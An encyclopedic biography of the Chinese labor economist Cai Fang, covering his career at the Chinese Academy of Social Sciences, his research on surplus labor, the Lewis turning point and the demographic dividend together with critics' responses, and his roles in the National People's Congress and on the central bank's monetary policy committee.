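# Cai Fang: Labor Economist, Academy Vice President and Legislator

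## Education and rise through the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 1976–2014

Cai Fang (born in Beijing, September 1956) is a Chinese labor economist. He has spent most of his career at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state's national research academy for the social sciences and humanities, where he directed the population and labor institute from 1998 to 2014 and then served as a vice president. He mainly studies the movement of Chinese workers out of farming and its effect on economic growth. He has also sat in the national legislature and advised the central bank. Many biographies of him are undated and still list posts he has left. WACS's *Cai Fang* (2022), a profile by an organization that counts him among its leaders, describes the vice presidency as a former post.

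Chinese leaders have sought his advice directly. On March 28, 2003, he lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on world employment trends and China's employment policy, according to *蔡昉* (2022), his profile page at the academy's university, UCASS. Abroad, Victoria University of Wellington's conference profile, *Professor Cai Fang*, introduces him as one of China's best-known economists, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, publishes his arguments about China's labor market in English. His offices account for part of this attention, but by 1990 he was already writing about farm workers and the barriers in their way, before most of them had moved.

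### The academy and its ranks

CASS carries out research and trains researchers. Each of its institutes employs full-time scholars in one field, such as rural development or population. Its graduate school has matching departments, where students learn from the institutes' researchers. Senior staff often hold posts in both an institute and the graduate school. Cai headed the graduate school's population department from 1993 to 2002, while he was first deputy director and then director of the population institute.

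A CASS "researcher" (*yanjiuyuan*) is equivalent to a full professor, and an "associate researcher" to an associate professor. Administrative posts are ranked separately, rising from head of a research division to director of an institute and then to the leadership of the academy. In 1995 Cai gained the right to supervise doctoral students, which was a further distinction.

### From a commune to a doctorate

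Cai began work in 1976 at the Fengbo people's commune on the outskirts of Beijing, one of the collectives that ran Chinese farming before the reforms. His CV, which a Japanese government research institute put online as RIETI's *CAI Fang*, describes him as an employee there. Baidu Baike's *蔡昉*, an entry in a Chinese online encyclopedia, describes him as a *zhiqing*, one of the "educated youth" whom the state sent to work in the countryside. The two descriptions are compatible, and the second explains why a nineteen-year-old from the capital was working on a farm.

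In October 1978 Cai entered the agricultural economics department of Renmin University of China. Chen Xiwen, later one of the country's most senior rural-policy officials, joined the same department that year, according to the biographical note in Joint Publishing's *中國尋路者訪談錄* (2024), a book of interviews with figures from the reform era. In *改革时期农业劳动力转移与重新配置*, a history of how farm labor moved during the reforms, Cai (2017) dates the reforms' start to two events of 1978. In December, two months after he entered the university, the Party leadership made economic development its main task. At almost the same time, 18 households in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, gave up team labor and divided the farming among themselves under contract. Household contracting then spread across the country and ended the commune system.

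Cai earned his bachelor's degree in 1982 and moved to the CASS Graduate School, where he completed a master's in economics in 1985. The academy's Rural Development Institute then hired him. He began his doctorate at the graduate school in October 1986 while keeping this job, was promoted to associate researcher in October 1988, and finished the doctorate in 1989. China Vitae, an English-language database of Chinese officials, gives him the equivalent title from 1985, but this looks like a mistake because his CV lists him as an assistant professor until 1988.

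Neither the CV nor the UCASS page gives his supervisors or the subject of his dissertation. His first book, *中国的二元经济与劳动力转移* ("China's Dual Economy and Labor Transfer"), probably grew out of the dissertation. Renmin University's press published it in 1990, a year after the degree. The timing and subject fit, but the university lists the book without connecting it to the dissertation.

### Surplus labor and hukou

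A dual economy has a modern, mostly urban sector alongside a traditional farm sector with much lower productivity. The farm sector typically holds surplus labor, meaning workers who could leave agriculture with little or no loss of output. China had many such workers because it had a large rural labor force and little land. Under the communes the surplus was hard to see, because everyone had a place in a work team. It became visible under household contracting, when each family farmed its own plot and could see how many workers the plot needed.

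These people could not simply move to a city. Hukou, China's household registration system, ties access to public services to a registered place and has separated rural from urban residents. In an essay in *中国“三农”重点领域改革发展的回顾与前瞻* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection on rural reform, the sociologist Li Peilin recalls that until 1983 the government strictly controlled the hiring of rural workers, their entry into cities and any change from agricultural to non-agricultural registration. The reasons included food security and the pressure to find city jobs for returning educated youth, a group Cai had belonged to.

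The first opening, a small one, came in 1984, when the Party's annual document on rural policy let provinces choose some market towns where farmers could settle if they supplied their own grain. Most people who left farming in the following years stayed close to home. By Li's figures, rural factories absorbed 22.86 million workers between 1985 and 1990, while only about 3.35 million went to work in cities.

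This arrangement came under strain just as Cai was finishing his doctorate. In September 1988 the Party leadership decided to cool an overheating economy, and the central government cut construction investment. Local authorities and banks forced many rural factories to merge or close. Kikuchi's 1992 study of Chinese labor migration, *中国における改革，調整政策のもとでの労働移動*, describes how rural job-seekers, by some accounts millions of them, poured into Guangzhou, Shanghai, Beijing and other large cities after the New Year holiday of 1989. Many had lost jobs in rural factories or on urban building sites. The political crackdown later that year did not stop them, and another wave followed in 1990. By 1995, on Li's estimate from sample surveys, more than 66 million rural workers had jobs in cities.

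Cai's later paper *劳动力迁移的两个过程及其制度障碍* ("Two Processes of Labor Migration and Their Institutional Barriers") distinguishes moving out of the countryside from settling in the city. He argues that reform had given young farmers a reason to leave, but the remaining barriers kept them from settling, and only further institutional reform would remove those barriers. In his 2017 history, he divides the process further into the rights to leave farming, to move and to enter other work.

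Many people who live in Chinese cities still lack urban registration. Zhang Xiaoshan, an economist at Cai's old Rural Development Institute, notes in Chen and colleagues that 66.16% of China's population lived in urban areas at the end of 2023, but only 48.3% had urban registration. In big cities, registration still affects schooling, pensions, health insurance and permission to buy a home or a car. Most rural migrants also keep a claim to land in their village, and their wages are often too low to bring a family to the city for good, so they go back and forth. In Zhang's view, China's dual economy therefore differs from the textbook kind, because the division is social as well as economic.

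### *The China Miracle*

*The China Miracle: Development Strategy and Economic Reform*, which Cai wrote with Justin Yifu Lin and Li Zhou, made him known beyond rural economics. Lin had returned to China after a doctorate at the University of Chicago and later became chief economist of the World Bank. Lin (2018), in *我在经济学研究道路上的上下求索*, a retrospective on his own research, dates the Chinese edition to 1994, while the UCASS list of Cai's works gives 1995.

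Lin traces the framework behind the book to the same retrenchment of 1988 that sent rural workers into the cities. Standard economics recommended raising interest rates to cure inflation, but the Chinese government cancelled investment projects by order instead. Most economists considered this irrational. Lin came to disagree, because many state-owned firms could not have survived at market interest rates, and some of them mattered for defense, basic supplies or employment. Had rates risen, the state would have had to rescue these firms with subsidies and print money to cover the deficit, which would have brought inflation back. Cancelling projects made sense given that such firms existed and had to stay open, but it was harder to explain why China had so many of them.

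The answer begins with a country's endowment of labor, capital and natural resources at a given time. A country has a comparative advantage in industries that make heavy use of whatever it has in abundance. For a poor, populous country, these are labor-intensive industries. Firms in these industries can compete without help, so they earn profits and invest them. Capital becomes less scarce, and the country moves step by step into more capital-intensive industries.

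After the Second World War many governments tried to skip the intermediate steps, and China gave priority to heavy industry from 1953. Lin described firms in such industries as not "viable", meaning that even under normal management they could not earn an acceptable profit in an open, competitive market. The state had to keep them in business by distorting the prices of capital and other inputs and by shielding them from competition. In China it also bought farm produce through a state monopoly to finance industry and supply city residents with cheap food. The advanced factories were built, but the policy misallocated resources and led to poor overall growth. It also matters for Cai's subject, labor economics, because heavy industry uses a lot of capital and few workers, so a country that concentrates its investment there creates few jobs for people whom farming does not need.

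On this account, China's reforms after 1978 worked because the government removed distortions gradually. It kept protecting the old firms for a time while letting new ones enter the labor-intensive industries that the earlier strategy had held back. Since roads, power supply and regulation were poor in most places, it improved them first in industrial parks and export zones. Rapid growth in the new industries then built up capital, and as capital grew less scarce, some of the old firms became viable. Those firms no longer needed subsidies to survive, so the state could withdraw them. Lin contrasts this dual-track reform with the "shock therapy" of the former Soviet bloc, where governments abruptly withdrew protection from firms that could not survive without it, and economies collapsed.

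Mainstream economists at the time considered such partial reform the worst option. The economist Yang Xiaokai later objected that a latecomer can grow quickly by copying technology and may therefore put off the constitutional reforms that restrain the state, so its growth does not last. Lin replied in a 2003 debate that lateness becomes a handicap only when a government defies comparative advantage. This reply does not address much of Yang's point, since a government can choose its industries well and still postpone political reform. The comparison with the Soviet bloc is also imperfect, because China began its reforms with most of its workers on farms. Moving them to other jobs brought large gains, and Cai treats that movement as a major source of the country's growth. A better industrial strategy helped create those jobs, but a more industrialized country with the same strategy would have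 had fewer farm workers to fill them.

The book appeared in English, Japanese, Korean, French, Russian and Vietnamese, and Lin reports that many universities abroad adopted it for courses on the Chinese economy. In 1996 Lin, Cai and Li published a sequel on state-owned enterprises. The Hungarian economist János Kornai had blamed state ownership itself for the habit of bailing out loss-making firms. Lin, working with Cai and Li, attributed the bailouts instead to the burdens the state placed on these firms, including the duty to provide jobs. If that is right, privatization alone will not end the bailouts.

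### From rural to population research

Cai spent part of 1991 and 1992 in the United States, at the Economics Institute in Colorado and at Stanford University's Food Research Institute. In August 1993 he became a full researcher and left the Rural Development Institute to become deputy director of the academy's Institute of Population Studies. He was a visiting fellow at the Australian National University in 1994. Between 2004 and 2010 he contributed to seven chapters in volumes on China's economy that Ross Garnaut, an economist at that university, edited with colleagues.

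Changing institutes altered Cai's emphasis more than his subject. Surplus labor can be studied as a farming question, by asking how many workers the land needs, or as a population question, by asking how many young people will reach working age and how long the supply will last. His book titles reflect the shift, moving from farm labor and agricultural reform in the early 1990s to mostly migration, urban employment and the labor market from 2000 onward.

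He became the institute's director in September 1998. During his tenure it took the name Institute of Population and Labor Economics (IPLE), which fit his research. He also ran the academy's Center for Human Resources Research and, from 2000, edited an annual report on China's population and labor. He was editor in chief of the *Chinese Journal of Population Science* and sat on the boards of leading economics and rural-studies journals. In these roles, he argued that China was running short of surplus labor (the Lewis turning point) and would soon lose the growth bonus of a young population (the demographic dividend).

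According to Baidu Baike, Cai was seconded from May 2006 to May 2007 to the South–North Water Diversion, the state project that carries water from the Yangtze basin to the dry north. He served as a deputy director of the body that built the main canal of the middle route and as a deputy head of construction on one of its sections, while remaining director of his institute. His own CV omits the posting, so the claim deserves some caution.

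His time as director ended when he was promoted to CASS vice president in July 2014. According to Baidu Baike, he held both posts until September, which would explain why *蔡昉简历*, an undated CV from the Beijing business school Tsinghua SEM, lists him in both.

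## Research on surplus labor, population and growth

As a labor economist, Cai is known mainly for two linked claims, that China was reaching the Lewis turning point and that it was losing its demographic dividend. The first claim applies a model that the development economist Arthur Lewis published in 1954.

### The Lewis turning point

Lewis's model starts from a dual economy with surplus labor on its farms. Families share what they grow, so even workers the farm doesn't need receive a share. Factory owners can hire as many workers as they need by paying a little more than that share. They reinvest their profits and hire more people at the same wage, so output grows quickly while unskilled pay barely moves. Once so many people have left that the farms have no workers to spare, employers have to compete for them. Unskilled wages then rise in both sectors, and the economy has reached its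 Lewis turning point.

In *Approaching a Triumphal Span*, a paper for a United Nations research institute, Cai (2008) argued that China was close to this point. Factories in the Pearl River Delta, the export region around Guangzhou, had trouble finding migrant workers as early as 2003. The shortage spread to the Yangtze delta and then to central provinces that had supplied many migrants. Cai thought the shortage had a demographic cause and would therefore get worse. Growth of the working-age population had been slowing since the start of the century, and he expected it to stop around 2010.

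Cai and his colleague Wang Meiyan also projected when new jobs would outnumber new workers. They assumed that non-farm output would grow by 8, 9 or 10% a year, and that each percentage point of growth would add either 0.297% or 0.230% to non-farm employment. Across the six combinations, the yearly increase in jobs overtook the yearly increase in people of working age between 2004 and 2009. This comparison covers only newcomers to the labor market, but employers could also draw on people on farms if tens of millions of them still had little to do. The argument therefore also depended on a count of surplus farm workers and evidence that migrants' wages were rising.

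The wage evidence came from urban labor surveys by Cai's institute. The 2001 survey covered registered residents and rural migrants in five large cities: Shanghai, Fuzhou, Wuhan, Shenyang and Xi'an. By Cai's account, the 2005 round covered 12. In the same period, he and the economists John Giles and Albert Park studied city workers who had lost their jobs, and his CV at RIETI lists two joint articles from 2006.

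Cai's figures from the surveys show migrants' average annual pay rising about 29%, from 12,890 yuan in 2001 to 16,580 yuan in 2005. *The Puzzle of Migrant Labour Shortage and Rural Labour Surplus in China* (Knight, Deng and Li, 2010) reports an analysis of the five original cities by the economists Du and Pan, in which migrants' monthly pay rose by only 11%, or 6% after inflation. Real pay fell by 4% among migrants who had left school after junior secondary, the largest group. Cai may have compared five cities with twelve, which could explain part of the gap. The five-city results give little support to the idea that unskilled workers were already scarce in 2005.

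The institute also made its case in the Green Book, the annual report on population and labor that Cai edited. The first volume of the English edition (2009) was titled *The Approaching Lewis Turning Point and Its Policy Implications*. Cai and Wang wrote chapters for it on rising labor costs, on China's "aging before getting rich" and on whether the countryside had unlimited surplus labor. Cai and his institute colleague Lu Yang later dated the turning point to 2004 in *Take-off, Persistence, and Sustainability* (Cai and Lu 2015).

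### How many workers were left?

Cai and Wang estimated surplus farm labor by comparing the number of farm workers with the number farming required. They subtracted 230 million people in non-farm jobs from a rural labor force of 485 million, which left 255 million on farms. They then added up the days of work that China's crops and livestock required. If a farmer works 230 days a year, farming needed about 180 million people, which left a surplus of 75 million.

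Knight and colleagues objected that the estimate depends heavily on how many days a year farmers are assumed to work. The surplus rises to 125 million at 320 days and falls to 25 million at 180. Assuming a short working year makes the surplus look small, but farmers may work few days because they have nothing more worth doing. Many people with non-farm jobs also help on the family plot. These problems are serious enough that the estimate cannot settle whether the surplus had disappeared.

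Jane Golley and Xin Meng, in *Has China run out of surplus labour?* (2011), argued that China still had abundant underemployed rural workers. The hukou system kept some of them from migrating and shortened the stays of those who did. If each migrant stayed twice as long, the number in the cities at any one time would double without more people leaving the farm. They projected that longer stays, more departures or both could raise the migrant population from 150 million to 300 million. Meng, who had co-written an article with Cai in 2006, also questioned the evidence from rising wages. According to a Paulson Institute summary of her views, she attributes part of the increase to minimum-wage policy, which she thinks the government based on a mistaken belief in a labor shortage. If she is right, wages rose partly because of the turning-point argument, so the increase cannot be used to prove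 it.

Cai replied that his critics relied on inflated farm statistics. Officially, agriculture employed 28.3% of Chinese workers in 2015, but Cai's 2017 history of farm labor puts the true share at 18.3%. He started from an earlier study that had redefined who counts as a farm worker and found the official share for 2009 too high by 13.4 percentage points. He then applied the correction to other years, a method he calls rough. The economists Brandt and Zhu had independently reached almost the same estimate of the overcount. Cai added that, on the official numbers, the farm share fell by only 2.2% a year between 1978 and 2012, less than half the pace of Japan and South Korea at a similar stage, which he found implausible for an economy that had changed so fast. The recount is persuasive, but the comparison with Japan and South Korea is weaker, since neither had hukou and a slow exit from farming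 would follow from Meng's argument.

Knight and colleagues concluded that labor shortages and surplus labor existed side by side. They used national household surveys from 2002 and 2007 to identify the characteristics of migrants, then looked for similar people who had stayed at home. In 2007, 13% of non-migrants fitted the profile of a migrant. Yet migrants' real wages had risen by almost 14% a year between the two surveys, or 7% after adjusting for workers' characteristics, city wages and what migrants could have earned at home. Knight and colleagues blamed institutional barriers for the fact that wages rose while many potential migrants remained in the villages.

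Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the turning point much later. Das and N'Diaye (2013) pointed out that wages were growing about 15% a year, but more slowly than productivity. Profits were therefore rising, which should not happen if workers were scarce. In *Chronicle of a Decline Foretold* (2013) they put the turning point between 2020 and 2025. Ge and Yang, in *Labor Market Developments in China*, doubted that the model fitted at all, because they found wages growing continuously in both town and country, without the break Lewis described.

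Later evidence supports Cai on the direction of change but suggests that 2004 was too early a date for the turning point. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2011), in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point*, sided with him because real wages had been rising since 2003 and had accelerated even in slack farming seasons, when surplus workers should be easiest to find. However, Zhang, Shao and Dong (2018), in *Reassessing the Lewis Turning Point in China*, used data on 70,000 rural households and found no convincing evidence of a turning point in 2004–05. They placed it around 2010. Knight (2020), in *A Tale of Two Countries and Two Stages*, moved some way toward Cai and sees evidence that China has entered the labor-scarce stage. Migrants' real wages grew by 12% a year in 2007–13, up from 8% in the preceding five years, and the income gap between city and countryside began to narrow after 2009. He cautions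 that minimum wages and new welfare payments also contributed, and he prefers the term "turning stage" because a country as large as China does not run short of workers everywhere at once.

### The demographic dividend

Cai's second claim is about China's age structure. When birth rates fall, a country has fewer children to support, while the larger generations born earlier are still of working age. Between 1980 and 2010, China's population aged 15 to 59 grew by 1.8% a year, and its dependency ratio, the number of dependents per working-age person, fell by 1.9% a year.

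A larger workforce contributed most directly to growth. Households with fewer dependents could also save more, and their savings paid for investment. Cai and Lu estimated that a 30-point fall in the dependency ratio raised investment by about 5.6% of GDP, with further effects in later years. Returns to capital normally fall as a country builds more factories, because it has no extra workers to staff them. In China returns held up for longer because new workers kept arriving.

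Many of these workers came from farms, which brought a separate gain in productivity. In 1978 agriculture employed 70.5% of Chinese workers but produced 28.2% of output, and its output per worker was about one-seventh of the level in industry. Average productivity therefore rose whenever a worker moved from agriculture to industry, even if neither sector became more efficient.

It is uncertain how much all this contributed to growth, and Cai's own estimates differ. He and Lu attributed nearly a quarter of China's growth between 1978 and 2010 to the demographic dividend. But they counted rising education as part of the dividend, and it depends on school policy as well as age structure. Excluding education, their figures imply a share of roughly one-sixth. The dividend's share of growth also fell long before the workforce began to shrink, from 38% in the 1980s to 11% in the 2000s. Estimates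 of the gain from moving workers out of farming vary just as widely. A study he co-wrote in 1999 put it at 21% of growth between 1978 and 1998, while his 2017 history gives 8.2% for 1979–2010.

### Estimating potential growth

To forecast the effect of a shrinking workforce, Cai and Lu estimated potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it fully uses its labor, capital and technology. They used a standard growth-accounting formula:

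growth of output = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × (growth of h + growth of L)

K is the stock of capital, L the number of workers and h their average human capital, measured mainly by schooling. The weight α is capital's share of national income. A is total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantity of capital and labor. It includes technology and the gains from moving workers to more productive work.

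For 2016–20 Cai and Lu projected potential growth of 6.65% a year. Capital supplied 61.5% of this, or 4.1 percentage points, and total factor productivity supplied 2.4 points. Better-educated workers added about 0.3 points, and the shrinking workforce took away 0.1. The same calculation for other periods gives the following contributions, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Capital | Human capital | Number of workers | Total factor productivity | Potential growth |
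|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–10 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| 2011–15 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| 2016–20 | 4.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 2021–25 | 3.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

The forecasts have been fairly accurate. By official figures, the economy grew by nearly 8% a year in 2011–15 and by about 6.6% in 2016–19, before the pandemic reduced the 2016–20 average to below 6%. Growth in 2021–25 averaged about 5.4%. An earlier version, *Population Change and Resulting Slowdown in Potential GDP Growth in China* (2013), gave lower estimates of 7.2% for 2011–15 and 6.1% for 2016–20, so the method's margin of error is at least half a percentage point.

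An accurate forecast does not prove that population caused the slowdown. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Ageing and Economic Growth in China* (2025) concludes that demographic change is important but does not explain most of it. In Cai and Lu's own estimates, potential growth falls by about 4.7 percentage points between 2001–10 and 2021–25, and the loss of the demographic dividend, as they define it, accounts for little more than a quarter of that. Slower capital growth accounts for the largest share. Another quarter comes from total factor productivity, which they assumed would keep growing at a fixed rate, well below the previous decade's average. Cai could answer that capital grew more slowly partly because labor had become scarce and returns had fallen, an effect the formula does not count as demographic. Including it would raise population's share of the slowdown, but the size of the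 increase cannot be calculated from these figures.

Justin Yifu Lin, Cai's co-author on *The China Miracle*, was more optimistic. China's income per head in 2008 was 21% of the American level, about the same share as Japan's around 1950 and South Korea's in the mid-1970s. Both countries then grew rapidly for some 20 years by adopting technology that richer countries already had, and Lin expected China to do the same. Cai and Lu replied that countries should be compared by when their working-age populations peaked, not by income. By that measure, China resembled Japan in the early 1990s, and Japan had since grown by less than 1% a year. Their comparison is as one-sided as Lin's, because Japan was already rich by then and had much less technology left to adopt from others. Cai and Lu in effect allowed for this by forecasting much faster growth for China than Japan had achieved.

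The two also disagreed about policy. According to *Potential Growth and Rebalancing in China* (Cai and Roberts, 2015), Lin blamed the slowdown on weak demand abroad after the financial crisis and wanted China to keep expanding investment. Cai and his coauthor Roberts, an economist at Australia's central bank, thought most of the slowdown was structural and that stimulus would therefore lead to inflation or idle factories. They noted that surveyed urban unemployment was 5.1% at the end of 2014, only slightly higher than in 2009. This is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the same article, unemployment had barely moved in the 2008–09 crisis because migrants who lost their jobs went back to their villages and were not counted in the urban figures.

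### The reform dividend and a shrinking population

Cai reasoned that if the slowdown was structural, the government should work on labor supply and productivity. He called the resulting extra growth a "reform dividend", disputing the common view that reform reduces growth. He and Lu estimated it by changing one assumption at a time. For 2016–20, raising average schooling by a year added 0.8 percentage points to potential growth, but the effect almost disappeared by mid-century. Cutting taxes on production by a fifth added a similar amount, and the effect lasted longer. Gradually raising the retirement age by five years added only 0.03 points at first. If total factor productivity grew one point faster each year, potential growth rose by 1.1 points, and by more later. A package of lower taxes, later retirement, slightly higher fertility and a small improvement in productivity added about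 1 point in 2016–20 and 2 points by the late 2040s.

In the simulation, higher fertility lowered growth until the mid-2030s, because children are dependents for at least 15 years. Cai and Lu still urged the government to let all couples have two children as soon as possible, because waiting would delay the eventual benefit.

Cai made hukou reform central to his advice, although these estimates do not show its effect separately. Reform would let migrants stay in cities and keep workers moving into more productive jobs. Cai and critics such as Golley and Meng held similar views on this, since easier settlement would bring more labor to the cities whichever side was right about the remaining surplus. In his 2017 history, Cai explained that reform had stalled because city governments pay for migrants' schooling, insurance and housing, while much of the benefit goes to the national economy. He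 proposed that the central government set targets for granting migrants urban registration and share the cost.

China's population has since begun to fall, dropping by 850,000 in 2022, the first decline since 1961, according to AMRO (2023), a body that monitors Asian economies. Cai and Lu had assumed a fertility rate of 1.4 children per woman until 2035, but the rate has declined sharply since the mid-2010s. The lower rate hardly affects their workforce figures before 2030, because the missing children would not yet have reached working age, but the later figures look too high.

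Cai wrote about the new situation in his book *The Era of Negative Population Growth*, and his later work gives more weight to demand. In 2015 he and Lu wanted the government to abandon policies centered on stimulating demand. In *Cai Fang on Promoting Growth With an Ageing and Declining Population*, published by Sinification, a newsletter that presents Chinese policy debates in English, he warns that if China does not share income more fairly, inequality will probably widen and weak demand will hold back growth. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one was aimed at debt-financed investment, since redistribution raises household spending without adding factories. But the later position does mean that faster potential growth is no longer enough, because a shrinking and aging population may not buy everything the economy can produce.

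## Offices in the academy, the legislature and the central bank

Cai could recommend hukou reform or better pensions, but only the government could introduce them. He made his case to the government through several offices, which overlapped for much of his career. He had a vote in the legislature and helped run CASS. His other posts were advisory.

| Office | Period | What it let him do |
|---|---|---|
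| Expert committees on five-year plans | 11th plan (2006–10) and 13th plan (2016–20) | Advise the planners |
| NPC Standing Committee | 2008–2023 | Debate and vote on laws |
| CASS vice president | 2014–2021 | Help run the academy |
| Vice chairman, NPC Agriculture and Rural Affairs Committee | 2018–2023 | Help draft and review rural bills |
| PBOC monetary policy committee | 2021–2024 | Advise on monetary policy |
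| Chief expert, CASS national high-end think tank | By 2022 | Guide policy research |

### Advising leaders and planners

In late 2002 the Politburo began holding regular study sessions, at which leaders hear lectures from scholars and then discuss the subject. Cai lectured on March 28, 2003. Employment was an urgent subject because state-owned firms had laid off tens of millions of workers since the mid-1990s and farmers were still arriving in the cities. His UCASS profile gives the lecture's title but not his recommendations. The invitation shows that leaders regarded him as an authority on employment. It is weaker evidence that they learned of the Lewis turning point from him, because he made his main case for it several years later.

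Cai also advised on the five-year plans, which set the government's economic targets and priorities. He sat on the expert committee for the 11th plan, according to his Tsinghua SEM CV, and on the one for the 13th, according to an undated profile from the Belt and Road Studies Network. Such committees comment on the planners' work but do not set the targets. For the 12th plan (2011–15), the government's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, commissioned him to forecast the labor market and urbanization.

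The 13th plan's target, growth of at least 6.5% a year, was close to Cai and Lu Yang's estimate of 6.65%. But leaders had already promised to double 2010 output by 2020, which by 2015 required growth of about 6.5% a year, so the government could have arrived at its figure without Cai's research.

Cai's UCASS profile lists seats on expert committees at the agriculture ministry and the national family-planning commission, and advisory work for Inner Mongolia and other provinces. He was also a delegate to the Communist Party's national congresses of 2007 and 2012.

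### Vice president and chief expert at CASS

Cai was appointed a vice president of CASS in July 2014, according to Baidu Baike, which cites a report on the People's Daily website. The State Council, China's cabinet, appoints the academy's vice presidents. They rank with vice ministers, according to *These 11 Chinese mainstream economists all call for govt aids* in the newsletter Pekingnology. Cai also joined the academy's Party group, the senior Party members who make its most important decisions.

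As a vice president, Cai helped run the whole academy, which took him beyond labor economics. He chaired its National Institute for Global Strategy, according to the Belt and Road Studies Network, and by April 2017 he also chaired a Silk Road research institute, according to Baidu Baike. Neither profile lists the parts of the academy he supervised. He continued his own research during these years, including 2015 work on potential growth and a 2017 history of farm labor.

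His term ended on March 16, 2021, when the State Council appointed Wang Linggui in his place, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2021). Cai was 64. Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026) still calls him a "vice-minister-level economist".

By July 2022 Cai was chief expert of the CASS national high-end think tank. Since 2015 the state has given selected research bodies this status, along with funding and research assignments. They advise the leadership, often in short internal reports. A chief expert guides this research but has no authority over the ministries that might act on it. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can compare government policy only with Cai's public advice, which may be more cautious or less specific than what he wrote for officials.

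CASS economists sometimes advise leaders in person. On May 23, 2024, Zhang Bin, a deputy director of the academy's world economics institute, briefed Xi Jinping before a major Party meeting on reform, according to Pekingnology. A month later Zhang argued in the Central Party School's newspaper that China should help its more than 180 million rural migrant workers settle in the cities. Cai had argued for this for years, so if the government adopts such a proposal, it is hard to tell whether Cai, Zhang or someone else persuaded it.

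### In the legislature

The National People's Congress (NPC) has almost 3,000 deputies and usually meets once a year. Its Standing Committee, with about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and passes most of China's laws. Members can question a bill, propose changes and vote on it, but the Party leadership settles major policies before they reach the committee. A member therefore has more influence over the details of a law than over its purpose.

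Cai served on the Standing Committee of the 11th (2008–13), 12th (2013–18) and 13th (2018–23) congresses. In the 11th he was also a member of the Agriculture and Rural Affairs Committee, one of the specialized bodies that draft and examine bills, and he became a vice chairman of it in the 13th. Baidu Baike mistakenly dates his posts in the 13th congress from March 2021. Kankanews, a Chinese news site, had already given him both titles in March 2019.

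One of the first large bills of his time there was the Social Insurance Law. The Standing Committee published a draft in late 2008, and by February 15, 2009, the public had sent in 70,501 comments. Health insurance and pensions then covered city residents but largely excluded migrants and rural people, and the draft aimed to narrow this gap. The committee passed the law in October 2010. Cai knew the subject well. He advised the World Bank that year on gaps in China's social insurance coverage, according to his CV at RIETI, and in 2011 he published an article on hukou reform and a single welfare system for town and country. His expertise may have carried weight in the committee, but it is not evidence that he influenced any particular provision.

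Cai probably had a more direct role in the Rural Revitalization Promotion Law, because the Agriculture and Rural Affairs Committee drafted it while he was a vice chairman. According to *Law on the Promotion of Rural Revitalization*, a page on NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, the bill was only a reserve project in the 2018 work plan. The Standing Committee first discussed it in June 2020, returned to it that December and passed it on April 29, 2021. The drafting committee still did not choose the policy, because the law was meant to give statutory support to an existing Party strategy, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Passes Legislation to Support Rural Revitalization Campaign, Curb Food Waste* (2021). The drafters could decide how to turn the strategy into legal duties, but they worked as a committee, so Cai's own contribution is unknown.

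### The monetary policy committee

On March 20, 2021, four days after Cai's vice presidency ended, the State Council announced in *State Council approves reshuffle of monetary policy committee* (2021) that he would join the committee, an advisory body of the People's Bank of China (PBOC). He and Wang Yiming, a former deputy head of the cabinet's think tank, replaced Liu Wei and Ma Jun.

The committee has 14 members. When Cai joined, ten were senior economic and financial officials, including the central bank's governor, who chaired it. One was the chairman of a large state-owned bank, and three were outside experts, according to Caixin's *Two New Members Chosen for Central Bank's Monetary Policy Committee* (2021). Revised rules of January 2024 kept the three expert seats, according to Peking University's *Prof. Huang Yiping Reappointed to Central Bank's Monetary Policy Commission* (2024).

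The committee meets every quarter and advises the State Council, which has the final say on major decisions, as Zuo explains in *China's central bank has named 2 new academic advisers, who are they?* It has no power to set interest rates. In 2020, Ma Jun, one of the members who left the following year, published an article with coauthors that proposed giving the committee full independence and control over the policy rate. The government did not do so, and the committee was still only advisory when Cai joined.

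Some analysts thought his appointment meant that the central bank would pay more attention to jobs. Bloomberg's *China Names New PBOC Policy Committee Members Focused on Jobs* (2021) quotes Bruce Pang, a strategist at China Renaissance Securities, who pointed to the new members' research fields and expected employment to become a focus of monetary policy. The timing supported this reading, as the government had just set a target of 11 million new urban jobs for the year and was playing down its growth target. In a speech that February, Cai had called for more and better jobs so that household incomes would keep pace with GDP. A commentary in the state-run China Daily, *Macroeconomic focus reflects priorities* (2021), also included employment among the aims of monetary policy, along with support for small firms and lower carbon emissions.

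Bo Zhuang, an economist at TS Lombard, drew a different conclusion. Ma had worked at Deutsche Bank, and his public remarks often moved markets. Zhuang thought replacing him with academics showed that the central bank was turning inward and communicating less with investors. Pang and Zhuang were both inferring policy from the members' backgrounds, and their views are hard to check because the PBOC publishes less about the committee's discussions than the US Federal Reserve does about its own. At the time, the PBOC was also preparing to withdraw some of its pandemic stimulus, which would not in itself help employment.

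The central bank could also do little about the labor problems that most concerned Cai. Lower interest rates can encourage firms to hire during a downturn, but they cannot retrain workers or give migrants access to city services. In *The Employment Challenges Facing China*, an essay about the pandemic and its aftermath, Cai argued that many of the lost jobs would not come back, partly because older and informal workers had left the workforce. He also expected a lasting structural mismatch, since growth based on innovation would create jobs that many workers lacked the skills to do. He supported measures against the immediate shock, but warned that short-term unemployment could worsen the long-term problem.

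In August 2023 Cai called publicly for more help for consumers. He feared that if households did not recover financially, their caution would become permanent and lead to a "balance sheet recession", in which people pay down debt instead of spending. According to *PBOC monetary policy maker Cai Fang has published a letter*, an article on the financial news site investingLive, he asked the government to use every reasonable channel to put money in residents' pockets, reform hukou so that migrants could settle in cities, and substantially increase basic social insurance and services for an aging population.

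Investors were then debating whether the PBOC would cut its one-year lending rate of 2.65%. All three of Cai's requests concerned things the central bank does not control, such as public spending and social policy. The first is worded broadly enough to include tax cuts, higher benefits or other ways of raising household income, though it is often understood as a call for cash handouts.

The committee's rules set an expert's term at two years, according to Caixin, but Bloomberg reports that in practice the government replaces experts after three. On March 19, 2024, the economists Huang Yiping and Huang Haizhou replaced Cai, who had served almost exactly three years, and Liu Shijin, who had served six.

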